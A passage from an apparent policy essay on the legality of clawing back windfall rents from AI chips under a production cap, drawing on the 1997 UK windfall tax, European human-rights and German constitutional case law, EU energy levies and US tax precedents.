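Britain had tried a simpler windfall tax 25 years earlier. Conservative governments had sold the telephone, gas, water and electricity companies and the main airports at prices that many people thought too low, and regulators had then let the companies earn high profits. Labour promised in its 1997 manifesto to tax the result. After it won the election, Parliament imposed a single charge:

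tax = 23% × (9 × average yearly profit in the first four years − value at sale)

The part in brackets is an estimate of how far the state had undersold each company. Shares in such companies usually sold for at least nine times annual earnings, so a company that averaged £200 million a year in earnings was worth about £1.8 billion. If the government had sold it for £1 billion, the gap was £800 million and the tax was £184 million.

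The charge raised £5.2 billion in two instalments, and the government spent most of it on helping unemployed people find work. It was easy to calculate from published accounts. Because it was based only on past years, a company could not reduce its bill by producing less or wasting money.

Despite its wording, this was a steep tax on profits. Under its formula, each extra pound of profit in any of the four years cost a company about 52 pence (23% × 9 ÷ 4). In *PPL Corp. v. Commissioner* (2013), an American part-owner of a British electricity company wanted to subtract the tax from its American tax bill. The US Supreme Court unanimously treated it as a tax on excess profits and allowed the credit. If a European chip levy also qualified for the credit, the US Treasury could end up paying part of an American cloud company's bill.

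The formula needs two changes for chips. A chip wears out, so three years of earnings make a better multiple than nine, and the no-cap value should replace the sale price. For the firm with 1,000 chips, that gives

23% × (3 × $12 million − $15 million) = $4.8 million

The 1997 tax had one serious flaw: it charged whoever owned the companies that year. Many people who bought cheap shares at privatisation had already sold them at a profit and paid none of the tax. Those who bought after Labour began talking about the tax probably got some discount, but earlier buyers did not.

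### What the right to property requires

The rule that covers most of the continent is Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty with 46 member countries, including Britain. It protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions but preserves the state's power to collect taxes. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides a tax case in roughly four steps:

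1. Did the state interfere with a possession? A tax always does, because it takes money.
2. Did the interference have a basis in law that people could find and understand?
3. Did it serve a public interest? Governments nearly always pass this step.
4. Did it strike a fair balance between the community and the owner, or did it make the owner bear an excessive burden?

Nearly everything turns on the fourth step, and two judgments show how it can go either way.

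*National and Provincial Building Society v. United Kingdom* (1997) arose from a change in how British building societies, which are mutual savings banks, paid tax on their savers' interest. Parliament wanted to tax some interest that would otherwise have gone untaxed in the switch from the old system to the new one, but officials drafted the rules badly. The Woolwich society challenged them and won a refund. Three other societies then claimed refunds, and Parliament passed a law that made the faulty rules valid from the start for every society except the Woolwich.

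The three societies lost in Strasbourg, even though the new law was openly retroactive and had ended court cases they had already begun. They had always known that Parliament meant to tax the interest. The judges thought the societies were trying to profit from a drafting mistake and that the public had a strong interest in preventing such a windfall.

*N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013) concerned a civil servant who lost their job after 30 years and was legally entitled to eight months' salary as severance pay. Parliament had introduced a 98 percent tax on the part of severance payments above 3.5 million forints, and the version that applied took effect about ten weeks before the job ended. The tax took roughly half of the whole payment, about three times the ordinary income tax rate.

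Hungary had a respectable aim, since voters were angry about lavish payments to departing officials, but it lost the case. The judges stressed that severance pay is meant to support people while they look for work, that the tax applied to one small group, and that its members had no time to adjust.

Chip holders look more like the building societies than the civil servant. They would be trying to keep an accidental gain, and a clawback would leave them with the $15,000 that each chip would have been worth without the cap. But Parliament had intended from the beginning to tax the societies' interest. A legislature that passes a cap without mentioning the windfall has shown no such intention, and holders could argue that it chose to let them keep the money.

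*N.K.M.* does not establish that 98 percent is always too much. The judges considered the rate together with the purpose of the payment and the suddenness of the law. A government would still be wise to stay well below 100 percent, and to watch how its levy combines with other taxes. Suppose a country takes 80 percent of the $7 million that the cap adds each year and also charges 25 percent corporation tax:

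| | Clawback | Corporation tax on the windfall | Total | Share of windfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm can deduct the clawback | $5.6 million | $0.35 million | $5.95 million | 85% |
| Firm cannot deduct it | $5.6 million | $1.75 million | $7.35 million | 105% |

In the second row, the firm would have been better off without the windfall. The 2022 regulation let each member state decide whether to allow deduction, which was less dangerous at a rate of 33 percent than it would be at 80 percent.

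Article 17 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects lawfully acquired possessions in terms similar to the Convention's, and requires fair compensation, paid in good time, when the state takes them. The Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. A purely national chip tax would therefore have to comply with the Convention and the national constitution, while a tax that carried out an EU regulation would also have to comply with the Charter.

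### Promises, and years that are already over

A legitimate expectation is a protected reliance on the existing legal position or on an official assurance. Under EU law, businesses cannot expect a government to leave the rules unchanged, and they have no claim if a careful business could have foreseen the change. To win, an owner normally needs a precise and unconditional assurance from someone with the authority to give it. A statement such as "No state will charge for the use of chips installed before 2028" might be enough, but a general one such as "We support our chip industry" would not be.

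German courts have the most developed rules on backdating. They distinguish laws that change the tax on a closed period from laws that change the future effects of past investments. Suppose the firm bought its chips in 2026. Germany would generally permit a 2029 law that taxes the chips' rents from 2030 onwards, even though it makes a past investment less profitable, provided that the public interest outweighs the owner's reliance on the old law. But a 2029 law that raises the tax on rents earned in 2028 would normally be unconstitutional, because that tax year has already closed. There are narrow exceptions, such as when the old law was confused or invalid, people already had reason to expect the change, or there is an overriding public interest.

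For income taxes, the period closes at the end of the calendar year, so a law passed in December can in principle reach back to January, though the German Constitutional Court has made this harder since 2010. In a case from that year, parliament had lowered the shareholding at which a private investor's profit became taxable from 25 percent of a company to 10 percent. The court ruled that parliament could apply the new limit to people who already owned shares, but could not tax the part of their gain that had built up before the law was published, because until then they could have sold without paying any tax.

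This creates a further problem for a legislature that acts slowly, because most of a chip's increase in value would come in the first days of a cap, or even before it. If national law would have let an owner sell tax-free during those days, a German court might bar the legislature from taxing any of that increase. A tax on later rents would avoid this problem because the owner would not yet have earned them.

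The solidarity contribution has raised the same issue at EU level. The regulation came into force on 8 October 2022 and covered profits since January. Vermilion, a gas producer, challenged Ireland's version, and the Irish High Court asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether it matters that 2022 had not yet ended when the regulation took effect (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). Ireland's own Act dates from 2023, after the year in question had ended.

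On 22 October 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos advised the Court of Justice of the European Union that the contribution was not retroactive, according to the Court's *Press Release No 153/26* (2026). He reasoned that governments introduced it during the tax year and that it did not permanently change how they tax energy companies. He accepted that national laws passed in 2023 were retroactive but would uphold them anyway, because they reached only exceptional revenue, which in his view nobody can have a legitimate expectation of keeping.

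If the judges agree, this would be the most useful European precedent for a chip clawback, because owners could not claim to have relied on a windfall they did not expect. But the reasoning seems too broad. A firm that did not expect a gain in January may still have spent it by December, believing that the year's taxes were settled. Rantos also relies heavily on the contribution being temporary. A chip cap might last ten years, and a levy that lasted as long could hardly count as exceptional.

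His opinion does not bind the judges, who had only begun deliberating in October. In a related opinion, *Case C-467-24*, Rantos (2026) considered whether Belgium could make its electricity cap stricter than the EU's by setting the limit at €130, taking everything above it and starting earlier than the regulation did. Producers also objected that Belgium sometimes presumed what they had earned and gave them little or no chance to prove otherwise. This complaint is relevant to chip regulators, who would have to presume a rent for firms that use their own chips. It would be prudent to let those firms show that the presumed figure is too high.

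### How Germany defended its cap on electricity revenue

The fullest judgment so far on the merits of taking a windfall comes from Germany. Electricity prices there peaked in August 2022 at ten times the 2021 average. A law of 20 December 2022 required power producers to hand over 90 percent of their "surplus revenues" from December 2022 to June 2023. Germany set a separate limit for each technology instead of using the EU's €180. For wind and solar, it started from the price the state already guaranteed for 20 years and added a safety margin.

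Twenty-two operators of solar, wind and biomass plants challenged the law, but the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 28 November 2024* (2024) rejected their case. They had argued that keeping electricity affordable was a task for the whole community, so the government should have paid for it out of ordinary taxes.

 

The judges replied that the law raised no revenue for the state. Producers paid the electricity grid operators, who passed the money to the supply companies, which used it to lower bills. Parliament was moving money between two sides of one market, so it needed only its power to regulate energy, not a power to tax.

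The judges still considered the measure a serious interference with the freedom to run a business. The producers had not caused the gas shortage, and their plants had not set the high price. The market had also worked as it should, since the price was the lowest at which supply could meet demand. Four things persuaded the judges to allow the measure anyway:

- Electricity is a necessity, and many customers could not escape the cost.
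- The revenues were far above what investors had expected when they built the plants.
- High prices could not bring new supply in time. Building a plant takes years, and nobody could count on the prices lasting.
- The measure ran for only seven months and left the producers their earnings from the August peak.

The Court stated, however, that a shortage that produces exceptional profits in a competitive market does not by itself justify giving those profits to customers. It recognised that high profits often serve the public by attracting investment. It added that a state cannot normally make private companies pay for a public purpose with which they have no particular connection. It also counted the paperwork as a burden, which cost producers an estimated €50 million, or about 7 cents for every euro that reached customers.

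The judges based the ruling on occupational freedom and did not discuss retroactivity, even though the law reached back nearly three weeks. In May 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court (2025) treated that ruling as having settled the questions in a further complaint.

A chip clawback would be easier to defend than the electricity cap on some of these points and harder on others. The argument about investment is stronger for chips because the production cap fixes their supply. The objection that the market was working properly is weaker because the state would be holding supply down. But computing is a necessity only for some customers, such as hospitals that read scans with AI, whose claim is like that of a household with an electric heater. An advertising agency that generates pictures has no such claim. A clawback that lasted as long as the production cap also could not be defended as a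 brief measure.

The German method would also restrict how a government could spend the money. The government could pass it from chip owners to the customers who pay the higher rents, since both belong to the same market. It would need a tax to fund pensions or even research into AI safety, unless it could show that chip owners had a special connection to the task.

### Which taxes a European government may use

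Germany is unusually strict about what counts as a tax. From 2011 it charged the owners of nuclear power stations for each gram of fuel they put into their reactors. The Constitutional Court struck the charge down in 2017, and the government had to refund more than €6 billion. The court held that the federal government may use only the kinds of tax listed in the constitution. The charge did not qualify as a consumption tax, because such a tax has to be aimed at what consumers use and reactor fuel is purely a means of production.

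An hourly charge on working chips, which is probably the safest design under the US Constitution, looks uncomfortably similar. Germany would do better with a surcharge on corporation tax or with payments directly to customers. Most other European countries give their parliaments more freedom.

Italy's levy on energy companies shows how a windfall can be measured badly. Italy imposed it in March 2022, before the EU acted, and based it on the companies' VAT returns instead of their profits. Companies such as Eni and Esso paid and then asked for refunds. The Italian Constitutional Court (2024) left most of the levy standing but objected to counting fuel duties as part of a company's gain, because the companies only collected that money for the state. A levy on a cloud company's whole turnover would also count money that isn't part of the company's gain.

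A levy must also avoid falling mainly on foreign-owned companies. Hungary set reference prices for gravel and other building materials below the market price, then charged producers 90 percent of whatever they earned above those prices. In *Commission v Hungary* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the charge mainly affected companies owned from other member states and that Hungary had no good justification for it. American cloud companies often run their European business through subsidiaries in Ireland or Luxembourg, which count as companies of those states. A country that set its size threshold just high enough to catch these companies and spare its own would risk a similar case. Targeting large companies is not wrong in itself, and Rantos accepts that the energy levies could do so on objective criteria.

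It is less clear whether the EU could impose a chip levy on all its members. Tax harmonisation requires every government to agree. The 2022 regulation avoided this by using a treaty article for economic emergencies, which needs only a qualified majority, and Rantos thinks that was lawful. The question became urgent again in 2026, when trouble in the Strait of Hormuz pushed up energy prices. The Irish Times' *EU ministers mull windfall tax on excessive profits of power companies* (2026) reports the familiar complaint that the companies' earnings were "not on the basis of enterprise or innovation". In November, Euronews' *EU windfall tax on fossil fuel profits legally feasible, study finds* (2026) reported a legal study's conclusion that a new tax could again avoid national vetoes.

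A chip shortage caused by the cap would be hard to justify as an emergency. Governments would have negotiated the cap for months or years and created the shortage on purpose, so they could hardly claim that it took them by surprise. Without emergency powers, the EU would probably need unanimity among member states to impose a levy, or would have to leave the levy to each of them.

### Three levies on a thousand chips

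Suppose a cap begins on 1 January 2028, and the firm's 1,000 chips are in a European country. For three years, the cap raises the chips' earnings by $7 million a year, and the state wants to take 80 percent of that increase, or $5.6 million a year. Whether a court would uphold the levy depends heavily on its timing and on any earlier promise.

| Levy | European Convention | German constitution | US Constitution |
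|---|---|---|---|
| Passed with the cap in 2027, for rents from 2028 | Very likely allowed | Likely allowed if it takes a permitted form | Likely allowed as an excise |
| Passed in February 2029, for rents from 2028 | Depends on the reason and the warning | Usually barred for 2028 | Probably allowed |
| Passed in 2029 for later rents, after a promise not to charge | Depends on the promise and the rate | Depends on the promise and the reason for breaking it | Allowed unless the promise was a contract |

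The levy announced with the cap is the safest. The firm learns of the gain and the charge on the same day, so it could never reasonably plan to keep the whole windfall. The levy also doesn't apply to any year that has already ended. Over three years the firm pays $16.8 million and keeps $4.2 million of the windfall, as well as everything the chips would have earned without the cap. An owner could still dispute the baseline, but would struggle to argue that the levy was an excessive burden.

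Under the backdated levy, the firm would owe $5.6 million for a year whose accounts it may already have closed. It might have paid the money out to shareholders or signed leases it would have priced differently had it known about the levy. In Strasbourg the state could cite the building societies' case, and its position would be much stronger if ministers had announced the levy in 2027 and parliament had merely been slow to pass it. In Germany the state would probably lose the $5.6 million for 2028 but could still collect for 2029 and 2030. Passing the law in December 2028, while the year was still open, would help the state, but a German court would want a good reason for taxing rents the firm had already received.

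If the Court of Justice follows Rantos, EU law would be more permissive than German law. A German levy could still be unlawful, because German judges apply their own constitution where EU law leaves a government a choice. They did so when they reviewed the electricity cap.

Whether the third levy is lawful depends on what the state promised. A promise of continued use would not by itself rule out a levy on the extra rent. If a statute said that no state body would tax the value the cap added, the firm would have a credible case against the levy.

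A court looking for a fair balance might protect only the extra $4 million that the firm in the earlier example paid for its chips because of the promise, while a court that enforced the expectation itself would protect the whole windfall. The more limited protection seems more likely under the Convention, where judges weigh the whole burden, and a government could improve its chances of that outcome by giving notice.

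American law would favour the state more in the second and third cases. The Supreme Court has allowed taxes to apply retroactively by a little over a year, and it does not regard tax laws as promises. An American owner who relied on an assurance would usually need something close to a contract to have a claim. Some savings banks had one in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), where the government had promised them favourable accounting rules in return for taking over failing competitors. When Congress changed the rules, the banks could claim damages.

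A yearly tax on the rise in value of unsold chips might be harder to defend in the United States than in most of Europe. It could fail there if Congress had not divided it among the states by population. The European Convention on Human Rights has no such rule, and a Strasbourg judge would mainly consider how much the tax took and whether the owner could pay it. Countries that wanted a common design could levy a charge on the rents owners actually receive, starting on the first day of the cap. Firms that use their own chips would still need separate treatment in each country, because an hourly charge suits American law but may fail in Germany.
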